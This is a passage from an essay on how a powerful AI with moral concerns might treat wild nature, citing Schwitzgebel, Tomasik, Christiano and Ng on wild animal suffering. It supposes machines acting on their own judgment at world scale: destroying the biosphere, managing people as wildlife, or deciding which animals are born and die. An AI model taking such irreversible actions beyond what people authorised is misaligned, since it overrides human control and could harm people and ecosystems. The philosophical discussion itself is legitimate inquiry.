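Such a machine would be reluctant to clear a rainforest even if its calculations favoured it, because it could not undo a mistake. Schwitzgebel also imagines a Daoist AI that values the world's untamed processes for their own sake and lets nature take its course. This is the most direct protection for wild nature that anyone in this debate has proposed, since it covers rivers and microbes as well as animals. One reader objected that an AI that viewed people as a nature lover views wildlife might feel entitled to manage them. Replying to an earlier comment, Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree that the Daoist attitude could conflict with treating people as partners. A cautious machine might also lose to a reckless rival.

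### Might a compassionate machine change wild nature?

A machine that cared about animals might not want to leave them as they are. A large female cod can lay millions of eggs in a season. If the population is stable, on average only about two of her offspring survive to breed. Most of the others starve or are eaten, often within days. Other species that produce huge numbers of young also lose most of them. If those short lives contain more pain than pleasure, wild nature may contain more suffering than happiness.

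In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Tomasik counts the survival of wild nature as a harm for this reason. He assigns made-up scores to the suffering that different futures might contain. Under a human-inspired AI, the scores add up to about −228, but preserving wild animals contributes only −0.2, less than a thousandth of the total. Most of the rest comes from digital minds that might suffer in simulations and experiments. A machine that shared these views would therefore have higher priorities than clearing the Earth, but clearing it would take few resources, and a powerful machine could act even on minor concerns. Christiano's reason for thinking that slight concern might save life is therefore also a reason to fear that a machine slightly concerned about wild animal suffering might destroy the biosphere.

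The evidence that suffering outweighs enjoyment in the animal kingdom is weak. In 1995 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng published a mathematical argument that it probably does, but in 2019 Zach Groff and Ng found a mistake in it and concluded that evolutionary theory alone can't settle the question. Also, most young cod die as eggs or tiny larvae, which may be unable to feel anything.

Even if most wild animals live badly, destroying the biosphere would be a crude remedy. Animals contain less than 1% of the carbon in living things, and few scientists think plants or microbes can suffer. A machine could remove animals and keep forests. It would need robots to pollinate the plants, though, because nearly nine in ten species of flowering plants rely at least partly on animals for this.

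Moral concern could also lead machines to improve animals' lives. Since 1978, European countries have put out bait containing rabies vaccine for foxes, and fox rabies has almost disappeared from western Europe. Machines could extend this to other diseases and use birth control to prevent starvation. A cautious machine would try such changes on a few islands first, because removing one parasite or predator can harm species with no known connection to it. If the trials worked, it might eventually treat every forest and ocean this way. The biosphere would survive, but machines would decide which animals were born and how they died.
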